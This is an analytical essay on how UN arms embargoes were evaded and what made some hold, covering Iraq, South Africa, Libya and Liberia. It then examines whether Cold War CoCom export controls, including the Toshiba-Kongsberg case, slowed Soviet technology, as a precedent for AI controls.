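UN panels have mostly named brokers and other intermediaries, not large manufacturers. In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (2009), DellaVigna and La Ferrara used share prices to investigate whether manufacturers were involved too. They reasoned that insiders and well-informed investors may know about illegal sales that the public does not. If fighting suddenly worsens in a country under embargo, that is bad news for a company that obeys the embargo, because it can't sell to the combatants and the embargo will probably last longer.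 But the share price of a company that sells illegally should rise, because its customers need more weapons and its law-abiding competitors stay out of the market. If the fighting suddenly eases, the effects should reverse.

The study covered 153 listed arms makers and eight UN embargoes between 1990 and 2005. It used 18 largely unexpected events, eight that worsened a war and ten that eased one, such as the killing of an Angolan rebel leader in 2002. For the three days around each event, it calculated each company's abnormal return:

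*abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × return of the national stock market)*

Here *a* and *b* describe how the share moved with its market in the previous year. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, a share that rises 3% while the market rises 2% has an abnormal return of 1%.

Nobody knew which companies were breaking embargoes, so DellaVigna and La Ferrara sorted them by the level of corruption in their home countries. They expected companies in more corrupt countries to risk less by breaking an embargo. After the war worsened, shares fell by about 0.4% on average for companies in low-corruption countries and rose by about 0.7% for those in high-corruption countries. The high-corruption group moved in the predicted direction in 13 of the 18 events. If each event were a coin toss, 13 or more would go that way about 5% of the time. There was no significant effect for all the companies together,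 which makes sense if the two groups were moving in opposite directions.

The study also looked at 33 events outside embargoes and found no significant difference between the two groups of companies. This counts against several innocent explanations, which should apply with or without an embargo. A war uses up old weapons that armies must later replace, frightened neighbours may buy more weapons legally, and companies in corrupt countries may happen to make the types of weapons that these wars require.

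That comparison is useful but not decisive. Under the study's model, a smaller gap should also appear outside embargoes, because worse fighting makes a future embargo more likely. A rough calculation from the study's figures puts that gap at about 0.4 percentage points. The estimates outside embargoes are close to zero, but their margins of error are wide enough to include 0.4. They are also wide enough that the innocent explanations could account for part of the 1.15-point gap seen during embargoes, though probably not all of it. The gap during embargoes shrank to about 0.7 points with a broader set of 35 events, some of them less surprising or important.

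Even if the interpretation is right, share prices reflect only what investors believed. They cannot be used to tell whether a manufacturer broke an embargo or sold to a broker who did. The averages also do not identify the companies responsible. The study's search for individual companies with repeated suspicious price movements mostly flagged cases in low-corruption countries, where most of the companies had their headquarters.

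DellaVigna and La Ferrara estimate illegal profits of $1 million to $3 million a year for the median company, and hundreds of millions across the industry for each conflict. These figures are much less certain than the share price movements because they assume that each event changed demand for arms by 20% or 40%, and the study had no data on that change. They are also hard to reconcile with the Liberian deals, in which five million cartridges cost $250,000, unless investigators saw only a tiny part of the trade. The losses in low-corruption countries are perhaps as informative as the gains elsewhere. If embargoes had no effect on sales, law-abiding companies would have no reason to lose value when an embargo seemed likely to last longer.

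### Leaks from armies that may import

Exemptions for recognised governments can let in large quantities of weapons. Somalia's central government forces received more than 20,000 weapons and 13 million rounds of ammunition between the partial lifting of the embargo in 2013 and September 2016. UN monitors found that the government had distributed significantly fewer weapons to its army than had arrived.

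According to Vorrath, soldiers in the conflicts studied by UN panels resold weapons or handed them to allied militias, and armed groups stole others. In Libya after 2011, the recognised government depended on militias for its security, so militias ended up with weapons it had imported legally. Governments exempt from an embargo also hide purchases they should report. Until at least 2019, official records in the Democratic Republic of the Congo listed payments for foreign military equipment and training as purchases of agricultural goods.

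Rebels can also get weapons from peacekeepers and government soldiers. In January 2000, RUF rebels detained and disarmed a Guinean unit of the UN force in Sierra Leone, taking hundreds of rifles, 24 machine guns and three armoured personnel carriers. The rebels also captured weapons from government soldiers and reportedly bought some from them.

### Civilian parts

Both sides in Libya used small drones for reconnaissance, and Tripoli's forces also received components for Turkish armed drones. In the eastern Congo, the Allied Democratic Forces, an armed group, built bombs with mining materials from Tanzania and with explosives, batteries and detonators from Uganda. Between November 2020 and March 2021, investigators recorded 36 incidents involving bombs with suspected or confirmed links to the group.

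The Libya panel considers dual-use technology a breach of the embargo if the warring parties are its main importers and put it to military use. A customs officer looking at a box of batteries has little chance of knowing whether it meets those conditions. Recipients can also change the purpose of a finished product after delivery. Patrol boats entered Libya legally as non-lethal equipment, and the Tripoli government's forces later upgraded them.

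In 2019 the Security Council banned the supply of bomb components to Somalia, where the armed group al-Shabaab had been making its own explosives for about two years. The listed materials also have legitimate uses, so suppliers of some of them only have to notify the sanctions committee. For the others, the Council only asks states to watch for suspicious purchases. A stricter ban would probably hurt miners and builders as well as al-Shabaab.

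### Who profits, and why courts convict so few

The risks and rewards vary a good deal between these routes:

| Route | Who gains | Who bears the main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor state | The sponsor, through influence over its ally | Hired fighters and aircrew; the sponsor mostly risks its reputation |
| Neighbour | Officials who help an ally or take a share of the deal | The neighbouring state, which may face sanctions |
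| Broker | The broker, air carriers and front companies | The broker, who may face arrest |
| Manufacturer | The company and its shareholders | Usually the broker, if the manufacturer has valid papers |
| Exempted army | Soldiers who sell weapons, and allied militias | Troops and civilians whom the weapons are later used against |
| Civilian parts | Traders and couriers | Couriers and local buyers, more than distant exporters |

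Brokers are the easiest participants to identify, but even they rarely face trial for breaking an embargo. Oxfam and its partners found that people or companies in at least 30 countries had broken embargoes. Many states had not made this a crime. In those that had, the supply chain was often so complicated that each participant could deny knowing about the whole operation. Air cargo companies that lost their licences could change their names and keep operating.

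The men behind the West African deals have been hard to convict for them. Italian police arrested Minin, but the arms case against him failed because the weapons had never passed through Italy. In 2009 Bout was in a Thai jail fighting extradition to the United States (UN Security Council, 2009). An American court later convicted him over a sting in which agents posed as Colombian rebels, not for his deliveries to Africa. The United States then returned him to Russia in a prisoner exchange.

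States have even more protection, because sanctions committees work by consensus and a single member can keep itself or a friendly state off a UN blacklist. When Rwanda sat on the Security Council in 2013–14, the committee on the Congo almost stopped working. Rwanda and Uganda rejected UN findings that linked them to a Congolese rebel group. In 2020 the Libya committee could not agree on the facts of the violations, and the European Union instead imposed its own sanctions on three transport companies, from Kazakhstan, Turkey and Jordan. Only three of the 20 names on the UN's Somalia list at the end of 2022 were there for breaking the arms embargo.

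Investigators disrupt some trafficking. The chairman of the Liberia panel told the Security Council in 2001 that some airlines had moved and some operations had stopped, while key individuals had changed their addresses and phone numbers. At the same meeting, Singapore's representative complained that successive panels named the same criminal networks and nobody followed up. She said countries under investigation needed to behave only until the panel's mandate ended.

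## What made some embargoes hold?

The UN embargo on Iraq from 1990 to 2003 is the clearest case of an arms embargo that weakened its target. It was also enforced far more heavily than most. Warships searched cargoes, inspectors worked inside the country, and the UN controlled the income from Iraq's legal oil sales. Other embargoes had narrower successes. Under embargo, South Africa struggled to get modern combat aircraft but made many other weapons itself. In Libya and Liberia, embargoes hurt one side in a war while its enemies kept receiving arms. Comparing these cases with the failures suggests eight conditions that help an embargo hold, though the evidence for some of them comes from little more than one case.

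### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

Days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. The Council kept the ban after the 1991 Gulf War, but promised to end the oil embargo once Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles.

A mainly American naval force enforcing the embargo on Iraq searched more than 12,000 ships in ten years, as Cortright, Lopez and Gerber report in *Sanctions Sans Commitment* (2002). Until 1994 it also checked ships entering Aqaba, a Jordanian port that handled much of Iraq's cargo. Lloyd's Register, a British shipping-services company, then inspected goods on the dockside there until December 2000.

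Inside Iraq, UN inspectors destroyed banned weapons and tracked imports that could help make new ones. *The 2004 Roundtable on UN Sanctions against Iraq* (Wallensteen, Staibano and Eriksson, 2005) describes the import tracking system that began in 1996. Inspectors had to receive notice of each dual-use item before it was shipped, including its arrival time and final location in Iraq. They could destroy undeclared items on the spot.

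The UN also controlled Iraq's legal income. For the first six years Iraq could export hardly any oil. The oil-for-food programme then let it sell oil, but the proceeds went into an escrow account run by the UN, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2007) explains. Iraq could spend the money only on approved civilian goods.

Cortright and colleagues estimate that from 1991 to 1998 Iraq imported $47.7 billion less in arms than it would have at its average rate in the five years before the Gulf War. That shortfall is about $6 billion a year, roughly what participants at the Uppsala roundtable thought Iraq had been importing before sanctions, which implies that recorded imports fell almost to zero. The US State Department estimates that Iraq's military spending fell from $22.5 billion in 1990 to $1.25 billion in 1997.

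The $47.7 billion estimate is probably too high, because Iraq was fighting Iran for about half of the five-year baseline. *Regime Finance and Procurement* (2004), by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, describes an economy already in crisis before sanctions, with heavy war debts and low oil prices. Without sanctions, Iraq might have bought only half as much as before, but the shortfall would still have been about $24 billion.

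Iraq still obtained a good deal of military equipment despite the embargo. The Iraq Survey Group's *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions* lists components for air-defence missiles, tanks, anti-tank missiles and combat aircraft, as well as night-vision equipment and devices for jamming satellite navigation. Iraq paid for them with more than $11 billion that it earned outside UN control. Over $7.5 billion came from trade agreements with other governments, chiefly Syria, Jordan, Turkey and Egypt, and about $2 billion from kickbacks and surcharges on oil-for-food deals. The Washington Times (2004), summarising the Survey Group's findings, reported that Syria was the main route for illicit imports from late 2000.

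Lopez and Cortright (2004) argue in *Containing Iraq* that Iraq's illicit income was far too small to rebuild the army, and that most of it went to existing troops, security services, palaces and bribes. They cite an official US estimate of $10.1 billion from 1997 to 2002, or about $2 billion a year if the Uppsala participants' rounding is right. If Iraq had spent all of that on weapons, the leak rate would have been about a third, measured against its pre-war imports. If Iraq would have bought only half as much as before the war without an embargo, the rate would have been two-thirds. The true rate was almost certainly lower than either ceiling, but the gap between them shows how much any estimate depends on the baseline.

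By contrast, British intelligence's assessment committee found no sign that a lack of funds was holding back Iraq's purchases abroad, according to MEED's *Financing a weapons programme*. Both claims could be right, because $2 billion a year is enough to buy nearly any component that a smuggler offers but not to replace the tanks and aircraft of a large army.

Enforcement also stopped some of the components. In 1995, after a tip from Israeli intelligence, a CIA team intercepted 115 missile gyroscopes on their way through Jordan. UN inspectors recovered another batch from the Tigris, where Iraqi officials had dumped it.

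Iraq's illicit purchases grew steadily from 1999, after the inspectors had left. The Iraq Survey Group identified eight new procurement partners between 1998 and 2003, including companies in Russia, India and Belarus. This timing suggests that inspection had mattered, but Iraq's illicit income was rising at the same time and support for sanctions was fading. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that disarmament alone should end the sanctions, which gave Iraq less reason to cooperate. The suffering of Iraqi civilians also turned opinion in many countries against the sanctions. Participants at the Uppsala roundtable agreed that the harm was considerable, although researchers had revised down an early estimate of more than 500,000 child deaths. MEED reports a claim that the United States and Britain were reluctant to press Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab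 Emirates over illicit trade because they needed those countries' support.

The arms ban only partly explains Iraq's weakness. The 1991 war had destroyed the factories where Iraq made ammunition, small arms and gun barrels. The general trade ban crippled the economy, and the government faced the threat of another American attack throughout. The Uppsala roundtable left open which of the measures had mattered most.

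### South Africa, 1977 to 1994

The Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa in November 1977 and lifted it in May 1994. South Africa evaded it through smugglers and sympathetic suppliers, and used what it obtained to build up its own arms industry around a state company, Armscor. One of the best-known products, the G5 long-range howitzer, drew on designs from the Space Research Corporation, whose founder, Gerald Bull, went to prison in the United States for illegal exports to South Africa. The industry continued after the embargo ended and found customers abroad. Fruchart and colleagues record that South Africa delivered infantry weapons and mine-protected vehicles worth $17 million to Rwanda between 1996 and 1998.

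Aircraft were harder to replace. South Africa could no longer buy new fighters from France, its main supplier, so it rebuilt its ageing French Mirages, reportedly with Israeli help. In 1987 and 1988 its pilots faced Soviet-made MiG-23s over southern Angola and lost the control of the air they had held earlier in the war. The embargo was probably one reason, along with the Soviet radars and missiles on the Angolan side, the arrival of more Cuban troops, and the distance of the fighting from South Africa's airfields.

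This evidence concerns what South Africa could field and is a poor measure of how much leaked through the embargo. A fall in artillery imports, for instance, could mean that the embargo was working or that Armscor had made imports unnecessary. Judged by South Africa's military capability, the embargo had mixed results. It left a gap in the country's air power but also encouraged the growth of a new arms exporter.

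### Libya in 2011

The Security Council placed Libya under an arms embargo in February 2011, while Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking protesters and rebels. Ships under NATO command patrolled the coast and intercepted arms and oil. Hugh Griffiths, a trafficking researcher at SIPRI, told the news agency IPS in 2012 that the patrols had really helped enforce the embargo against Gaddafi's government.

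That is an expert's judgement rather than a count of the weapons that never arrived. NATO was also bombing Gaddafi's forces and grounding his aircraft, and he was dead within eight months, so the embargo had little time to affect the war by itself. It also worked only against Gaddafi, since France and others armed the rebels.

The embargo on Libya that began in 1992 covered more routes at once than the one during the later civil war, when many weapons came by air and sea patrols were much less effective. According to Fruchart and colleagues, American and European ships patrolled the Mediterranean while a flight ban hindered deliveries by air. On land, Libya's neighbours Chad and Egypt were either hostile to it or open to American pressure. In 1999 Libya, which had been the world's seventh-largest arms importer in the 1980s, handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing, and it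 later gave up its nuclear programme. But it had kept up its dealings with the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology, and sea patrols are a poor way to find small components and technical knowledge.

### Liberia and Sierra Leone after Resolution 1343

The Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Liberia in 1992 but did not set up a committee to oversee it until 1995. In March 2001, after UN investigators had traced the Sierra Leonean rebels' weapons through Liberia, the Council passed Resolution 1343, which renewed the arms embargo, banned imports of Liberian diamonds and restricted officials' travel. Fruchart and colleagues, writing in 2007, knew of no other case in which the Council had expressly punished a state for breaking an arms embargo. It had not done the same to Rwanda or Uganda, although UN experts reported that both had supplied weapons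 to groups in the Congo.

No one counted how many weapons the resolution kept out. Large shipments still reached Liberia in 2002. In Sierra Leone, the rebels accepted a ceasefire and began to work with UN peacekeepers. Cortright and colleagues partly credit the sanctions on Liberia for this change, but they give equal prominence to the arrival of British troops and the rebels' defeats by the Guinean army.

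The forces of Liberian president Charles Taylor held small stocks of ammunition and depended on regular deliveries. Fruchart and colleagues found that seizures of shipments in the early 1990s coincided with military setbacks, and that ammunition shortages tended to accompany peace talks. Fighting resumed when deliveries did. The pattern recurred in August 2003, when Nigerian peacekeepers who had reached the capital days earlier seized a shipment that reportedly weighed between 10 and 22 tonnes. Taylor left office that month.

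The rebels fighting Taylor were getting supplies from their own backers at decisive moments in the battle, although the embargo covered the whole country. The embargo's failure to stop those supplies therefore contributed to his defeat. An international court had also indicted him in June, and foreign governments were pressing him to leave.

### Peacekeepers, borders and the great powers

Fruchart and colleagues also looked for influences on targets' behaviour across the 27 UN embargoes in their study. Their results bear only indirectly on supply, but they help check conclusions drawn from a few famous cases.

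Targets improved their behaviour more often when they had less access to neighbouring states. The researchers recorded how many land borders a target could use each year without permission from the authorities there. Behaviour improved in 36% of the 55 yearly observations in which access was most limited, which implies a figure of about 17% for the other 72. The result is statistically significant, but cause and effect may run the other way, because a target that has made peace has less need to smuggle weapons across a border.

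Behaviour improved in 24% of observations with UN monitoring and enforcement, compared with 25% of all observations. Iraq explains much of this apparent lack of effect. Its embargo probably did the most to cut supply, and inspectors watched the country closely, but the researchers found no year of satisfactory behaviour, so the embargo counts as a failure when judged by conduct. Excluding embargoes aimed at threats to global security, such as Iraq's, behaviour improved in 32% of observations with monitoring and about 26% of those without it.

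In embargoes meant to settle wars or strengthen governments, behaviour improved in 47% of observations where UN peacekeepers were present, against 29% overall. Fruchart and colleagues warn that the peacekeepers may not have caused the improvement, since the UN may send them mainly to places where fighters are already willing to cooperate. West African peacekeepers in Liberia and Sierra Leone even helped to arm the factions they favoured.

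The study describes problems in transit states but does not quantify them. Customs services had too few staff and poor detection equipment, some officials were corrupt, and others could not recognise a forged end-user certificate. Container shipping makes inspection harder because ports can open only a fraction of the containers. According to IPS, SIPRI found that companies based in the EU, NATO or other rich countries owned more than 60% of the ships involved in reported cases of sanctions-busting and of arms and drug trafficking. Many owners probably did not know what their ships were carrying.

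The five permanent members of the Security Council can undermine an embargo before it begins. Fruchart and colleagues identified 21 threats to impose an embargo, and after 9 of them at least one of the five gave the target military support.

The embargo on the former Yugoslavia from 1991 to 1996 best shows what happens when the great powers disagree. Several countries ran an elaborate monitoring system, but weapons still flowed in. The Yugoslav army, which sided with the Serbs, had roughly a nine-to-one advantage over the Bosnian government's forces, and the embargo preserved it. The United States tried to have the embargo lifted and tacitly approved Iranian deliveries to the Bosnians, a problem that more inspectors would have done little to fix.

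### Eight conditions and the evidence for them

1. Few suppliers can provide the goods. Only a handful of countries could have sold Iraq or South Africa modern combat aircraft. Assault rifles have many more sources. Cortright and colleagues cite a report that a Kalashnikov cost $200 in a Mogadishu market, below the official price, after years of embargo on Somalia.

2. The suppliers agree on the embargo and its purpose. Iraq found it much harder to buy arms in the early 1990s, when the great powers broadly agreed, than after 1998. In the former Yugoslavia, disagreement defeated even close monitoring.

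3. Transit states and neighbours cooperate. Jordan let American agents intercept missile parts, while Syria became a main route for Iraq's illicit imports. In 1998 the Yugoslav army deployed along the border between Kosovo and Macedonia, and the price of a rifle reportedly rose from 50 to 1,000 German marks. Growing demand for weapons in Kosovo may explain part of that rise. Afghanistan under the Taliban shows the opposite case: officials could watch the two main roads from Pakistan, but not the many mountain trails.

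4. The goods are bulky, or stop working without spare parts, service or fresh supplies. Iraq's heavy weapons wore out, and Liberian fighters ran short of ammunition. The advantage has limits, because spare parts are easier to hide than the weapons they repair. Iraq smuggled parts for tanks and aircraft.

5. Someone can check what happens at the destination. UN inspectors in Iraq could trace imports to individual sites and destroy what they found. The peacekeepers' seizure in Liberia is weaker support, since they caught a shipment on arrival and did not follow goods to their users.

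6. Outsiders control the target's money. The UN held Iraq's legal oil revenue, although illicit income grew around it. In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA lost revenue and military strength after the Security Council banned its diamonds in 1998, and UN monitors later reported that hardly any weapons were reaching it. But UNITA was also losing its diamond fields in battle, which Cortright and colleagues consider more important. Vorrath notes that the Council has since added export bans on certain natural resources to other arms embargoes, for the same reason.

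7. Those who help the target pay a price. Liberia after Resolution 1343 is the main example among states. Punishment of individuals has been slow. A Dutch court sentenced a timber trader, Guus Kouwenhoven, to eight years in prison for breaking the Liberian embargo, but an appeal court acquitted him in 2008. A retrial ended in a 19-year sentence in 2017, long after the war.

8. The target has no quick substitute. *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), a UN document, describes how heavily those programmes had relied on foreign equipment, parts and materials since the 1970s. South Africa could replace imported artillery within a few years but not advanced fighters, and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia barely needed imports at all.

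Several cases support the conditions concerning suppliers, transit states, the type of goods and substitutes, including embargoes that failed where the condition was missing. Cooperation by neighbours has the broadest support because the comparison of 27 embargoes also supports it. The evidence for controlling money comes mainly from Iraq and Angola, but the UN held most of a government's legal income only in Iraq, and the war explains the outcome in Angola at least as well. The evidence for thorough checks at the destination comes almost entirely from Iraq, and the evidence for penalising states that help the target comes from Liberia.

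Even the better-supported conditions are hard to separate from one another. A large weapon such as a fighter aircraft usually has few makers, needs regular servicing and is difficult to copy, so any or all of these conditions could explain why it is scarce under an embargo. The embargo on Iraq in the mid-1990s met most of the eight conditions, so that case cannot show which of them were necessary.

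## Did Cold War export controls keep technology from the Soviet bloc?

Western export controls slowed the flow of technology to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War but never came close to stopping it. The Soviet Union bought, smuggled, stole and copied technology on a large scale, yet in the mid-1980s it was still years behind in chips and computers. Its own economy probably contributed more to that lag than the controls did, though nobody has cleanly separated the two effects. This history is a closer precedent for AI controls than most arms embargoes, because many of the disputed goods had civilian uses and the target was a large industrial power.

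### CoCom's rules

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950 and closed in 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom's three secret lists, which covered nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods. The dual-use list included goods made mainly for producing weapons and goods that the Soviet bloc lacked and would find hard to make.

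Every member had to agree to any restriction and to any exception. A company that wanted to sell a listed item asked its own government, which put the request to the committee, where any other member could block it. Each government could decide alone on sales of items in the less sensitive half of the dual-use list.

CoCom's decisions were recommendations with no treaty behind them, and it could not punish a member that ignored them. It had a staff of about a dozen and relied on each country's customs officers and police for enforcement. Governments chose which sales to bring to the committee. Only the United States tried to control what happened to its goods after the first sale, and some allies resented this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Goods could also reach the Soviet bloc through Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, which were not members.

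A dispute in 1976 shows how this system could penalise members that followed the rules. The Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then changed its mind because France could supply similar machines, and asked CoCom for an exception. Investigators found that French firms had already exported such presses without asking CoCom. CoCom still rejected the American request because France never admitted to the sales.

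*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that exceptions to the controls also rose to thousands a year in the 1970s, when relations between the superpowers improved. One exception let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball bearings. The machines probably helped the Soviet Union improve the guidance of its ballistic missiles.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

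The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began in 1980, when a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB sought machines that could cut large, smooth ship propellers. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to find. The buyers approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, which took the request to Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests before, but Lind and Mastanduno write that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment.

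In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines for about $17 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes each as two storeys high and weighing more than 220 tonnes. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided them and software for designing propellers. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export.

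CoCom banned the sale of machine tools that could cut along three or more axes, and Toshiba Machine's could cut along nine. The company therefore told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for the simpler model too. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where two were in place by December 1983. That year Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more machines, with five axes, for $10.7 million, and disguised them as drilling equipment. They were all running by late 1984.

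Nobody compared these machines with the paperwork, so their size did not make them easier to control, although bulky goods are supposed to be. Wrubel reports that none of the ministry's export inspectors questioned the first application.

Accounts of the discovery differ. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager demanded money for his silence in December 1985 and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had pieced it together from a series of clues. The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990) recounts that Japan rejected American complaints twice in 1986, the second time using information from Toshiba, and admitted the breach only in mid-1987, after reports in the American press. Toshiba then hired lawyers to investigate. According to The Christian Science Monitor, they concluded that top managers at Toshiba Machine had approved the sales. Time's *Beware Of Machines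 in Disguise* adds that the lawyers' report described stifled whistle-blowers and burned records.

The damage is much harder to establish than the deception. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to compensate. Other estimates collected by King's College London range from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a spread to give any of them much weight.

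The timing also casts doubt on the larger claims. The War Horse, an American military news site, reports that the Soviet navy deployed submarines that were much harder to track in the early 1980s, when Toshiba's machines had barely been installed. An American spy ring led by John Walker had already warned Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their noise. US officials later thought that the five-axis machines had made the submarine propellers and the nine-axis ones had made propellers for aircraft carriers, in which case any benefit to submarines would have come in 1984 or later. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* notes that American authorities contradicted one another about whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. The machines may well have helped the Soviet navy make good propellers in quantity, but its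 first quiet submarines probably didn't depend on them.

The punishment was severe by CoCom's standards. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and C. Itoh from selling machine tools to the Soviet bloc for three months. King's College London estimates that the ban cost Toshiba Machine over $100 million in business, more than three times the value of the two sales. A Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. In August 1988 the US Congress passed sanctions against the firms despite the administration's opposition.

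Japan also raised the maximum prison sentence for such breaches from three years to five and planned to increase its CoCom inspectors from 34 to 80. But The Christian Science Monitor found that Japan's trade ministry could still decide whether to consult the foreign ministry about a sale.

### The Soviet acquisition programme

Most Soviet acquisitions attracted far less attention. The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two acquisition programmes, drawing partly on documents from a KGB source code-named Farewell.

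The first served weapons designers, who wanted blueprints and single pieces of equipment to study or copy. A commission overseeing military industry listed their requests, sometimes with a budget and the name of the Western company, and assigned each one to the KGB, military intelligence or another agency. In the early 1980s it listed more than 3,500 requests a year. One was for an American machine that tested memory chips. Soviet agents obtained it and engineers copied its design, which saved them several hundred man-years of work.

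The second programme bought equipment in bulk for factories. Soviet trade officials worked with private brokers, who used false descriptions, dummy companies and invented end users, much as arms traffickers do. Over about ten years the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, though some were not subject to export controls. The Department of Defense identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in diversions.

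Computers were another target. The VAX, a powerful minicomputer, went on sale in the United States in 1978. In 1983 smugglers sent VAX equipment towards the Soviet Union through South Africa, and West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of the shipment. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Galeev and Sastry write that this diversion directly boosted Soviet missile and aerospace design. The seized equipment cannot have contributed to that, and they give no details of what got through.

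Even one machine could have helped Soviet engineers build copies. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) predicted that they would produce a computer that could run VAX software by the end of 1985, seven years after the original. It judged that a later VAX would be easier to copy because its processor had four circuit boards instead of 23.

### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

The CIA based its estimates on when each country first delivered civilian products that did the same job. As of November 1984, it put the Soviet lag at:

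| Technology | Years behind the United States |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframe computers | 7–8 |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 |
| Magnetic disk storage | About 10 |

Comparing the dates of first deliveries understates the Soviet lag, because Soviet factories made so few of these products. The CIA suspected that Soviet microprocessor production was between a thousandth and a hundredth of the 60 million that companies elsewhere shipped in 1983. For mainframes, it added about four years to its estimate of the lag to account for quantity, quality and value for money.

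It is less clear whether the Western lead was shrinking. The Department of Defense said the lead in microelectronics had fallen from between 10 and 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years a decade later, largely because of equipment the Soviet Union had acquired. The later figure matches the CIA's estimate for microprocessors, but the earlier one is doubtful. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's work on export controls, put the American lead in electronics at only two to five years. If he was right, the lead had hardly shrunk. The CIA expected the lead in computing to grow slightly during the rest of the 1980s.

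### Controls or the Soviet economy?

The CIA listed many reasons for the Soviet lag in computing, and export controls were not among them. Planners could not respond quickly when a design changed, and factory managers cared more about meeting quotas than about quality. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what colleagues elsewhere had done. Soviet officials also worried that computers would weaken their control over information.

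The Soviet Union could get everything it asked for and still fail to make good use of it, as happened at a factory in Yerevan, now the capital of Armenia. A Japanese firm built the factory to make plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that resists radiation, and handed it over in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but because Soviet metals were of poor quality, it produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity. The Japanese firm had stopped making plated-wire memory in the year of the handover, so the product would have been outdated even if the plant had worked perfectly.

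Other industries had similar trouble. Soviet chemical plants kept depending on Western equipment after large initial imports, according to research by the economist Philip Hanson that Lind and Mastanduno cite. Managers at one plant made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning three times anticlockwise. Soviet agencies also competed with one another. According to Galeev and Sastry, a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Olympic committee could all be trying to get the same IBM computer.

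The controls may still have had some effect. Soviet agencies met only about a third of their requests for Western documents and equipment each year, which the Department of Defense took as a sign that controls, counterintelligence and companies' own security were making some difference. If every request had the same one-in-three chance each year, the average wait would be three years. This is only an illustration, because agencies probably filled the easy requests first and designers may have asked for more than they needed. The one-third figure also can't show what share of technology got past the controls, because nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have bought on an open market.

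Western technology clearly helped the Soviet Union when it arrived. A 1983 intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, called it a major factor in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers. The CIA's computing study said that complete factories or detailed production know-how could narrow particular gaps, at least for a time. Freer sales would therefore likely have helped the Soviet Union more, despite the Yerevan case. Hanson concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

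The two causes also reinforced each other. Buyers who cannot order a production line may have to copy a sample instead, which takes years. An economy with better suppliers and stronger incentives would have copied faster or designed its own products, so the same control would have delayed it less. It therefore makes little sense to assign a fixed number of years to each cause. Still, the evidence suggests that the controls limited mass production more than they kept the best technology from the military. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority, low-volume projects, and that the shortages affected other users.

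### Did CoCom work?

Galeev and Sastry say that the controls kept technology from the Soviet bloc "for all intents and purposes", although in the same essay they call enforcement the controls' great weakness and the results mixed. Lind and Mastanduno, who are more sceptical, argue that the Soviet Union still got key technologies. They also argue that control lists grow, which weakens enforcement and tempts suppliers to defect, and that American efforts to force allies to comply damaged alliances.

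The lists grew at times. In the late 1970s the Pentagon listed critical technologies in 15 broad areas, because officials had come to see manufacturing know-how as more important than finished products. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. But the lists also shrank. Early versions included typewriters, according to Galeev and Sastry. Lind and Mastanduno themselves think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, after it settled on a narrow embargo.

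The claim that longer lists weakened enforcement is less convincing. Exceptions multiplied in the 1970s largely because détente made governments keener to trade. Toshiba Machine broke the rules by selling a tool for making submarine propellers, which would belong on even a very short list. Unpunished French sales seem to have mattered more than the length of the list.

The Soviet Union plainly got key technologies, but that is weak evidence about what the controls achieved, since it might have got much more without them. Galeev and Sastry's verdict may give the controls too much credit, because the West might have kept its lead in computing even if it had sold freely. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls plausibly helped to preserve that lead, so their disagreement with Galeev and Sastry is less about the facts than about what should count as success. CoCom did not stop the Soviet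 Union from becoming a military rival, but it probably delayed Soviet progress in some technologies, by an amount that nobody has measured.

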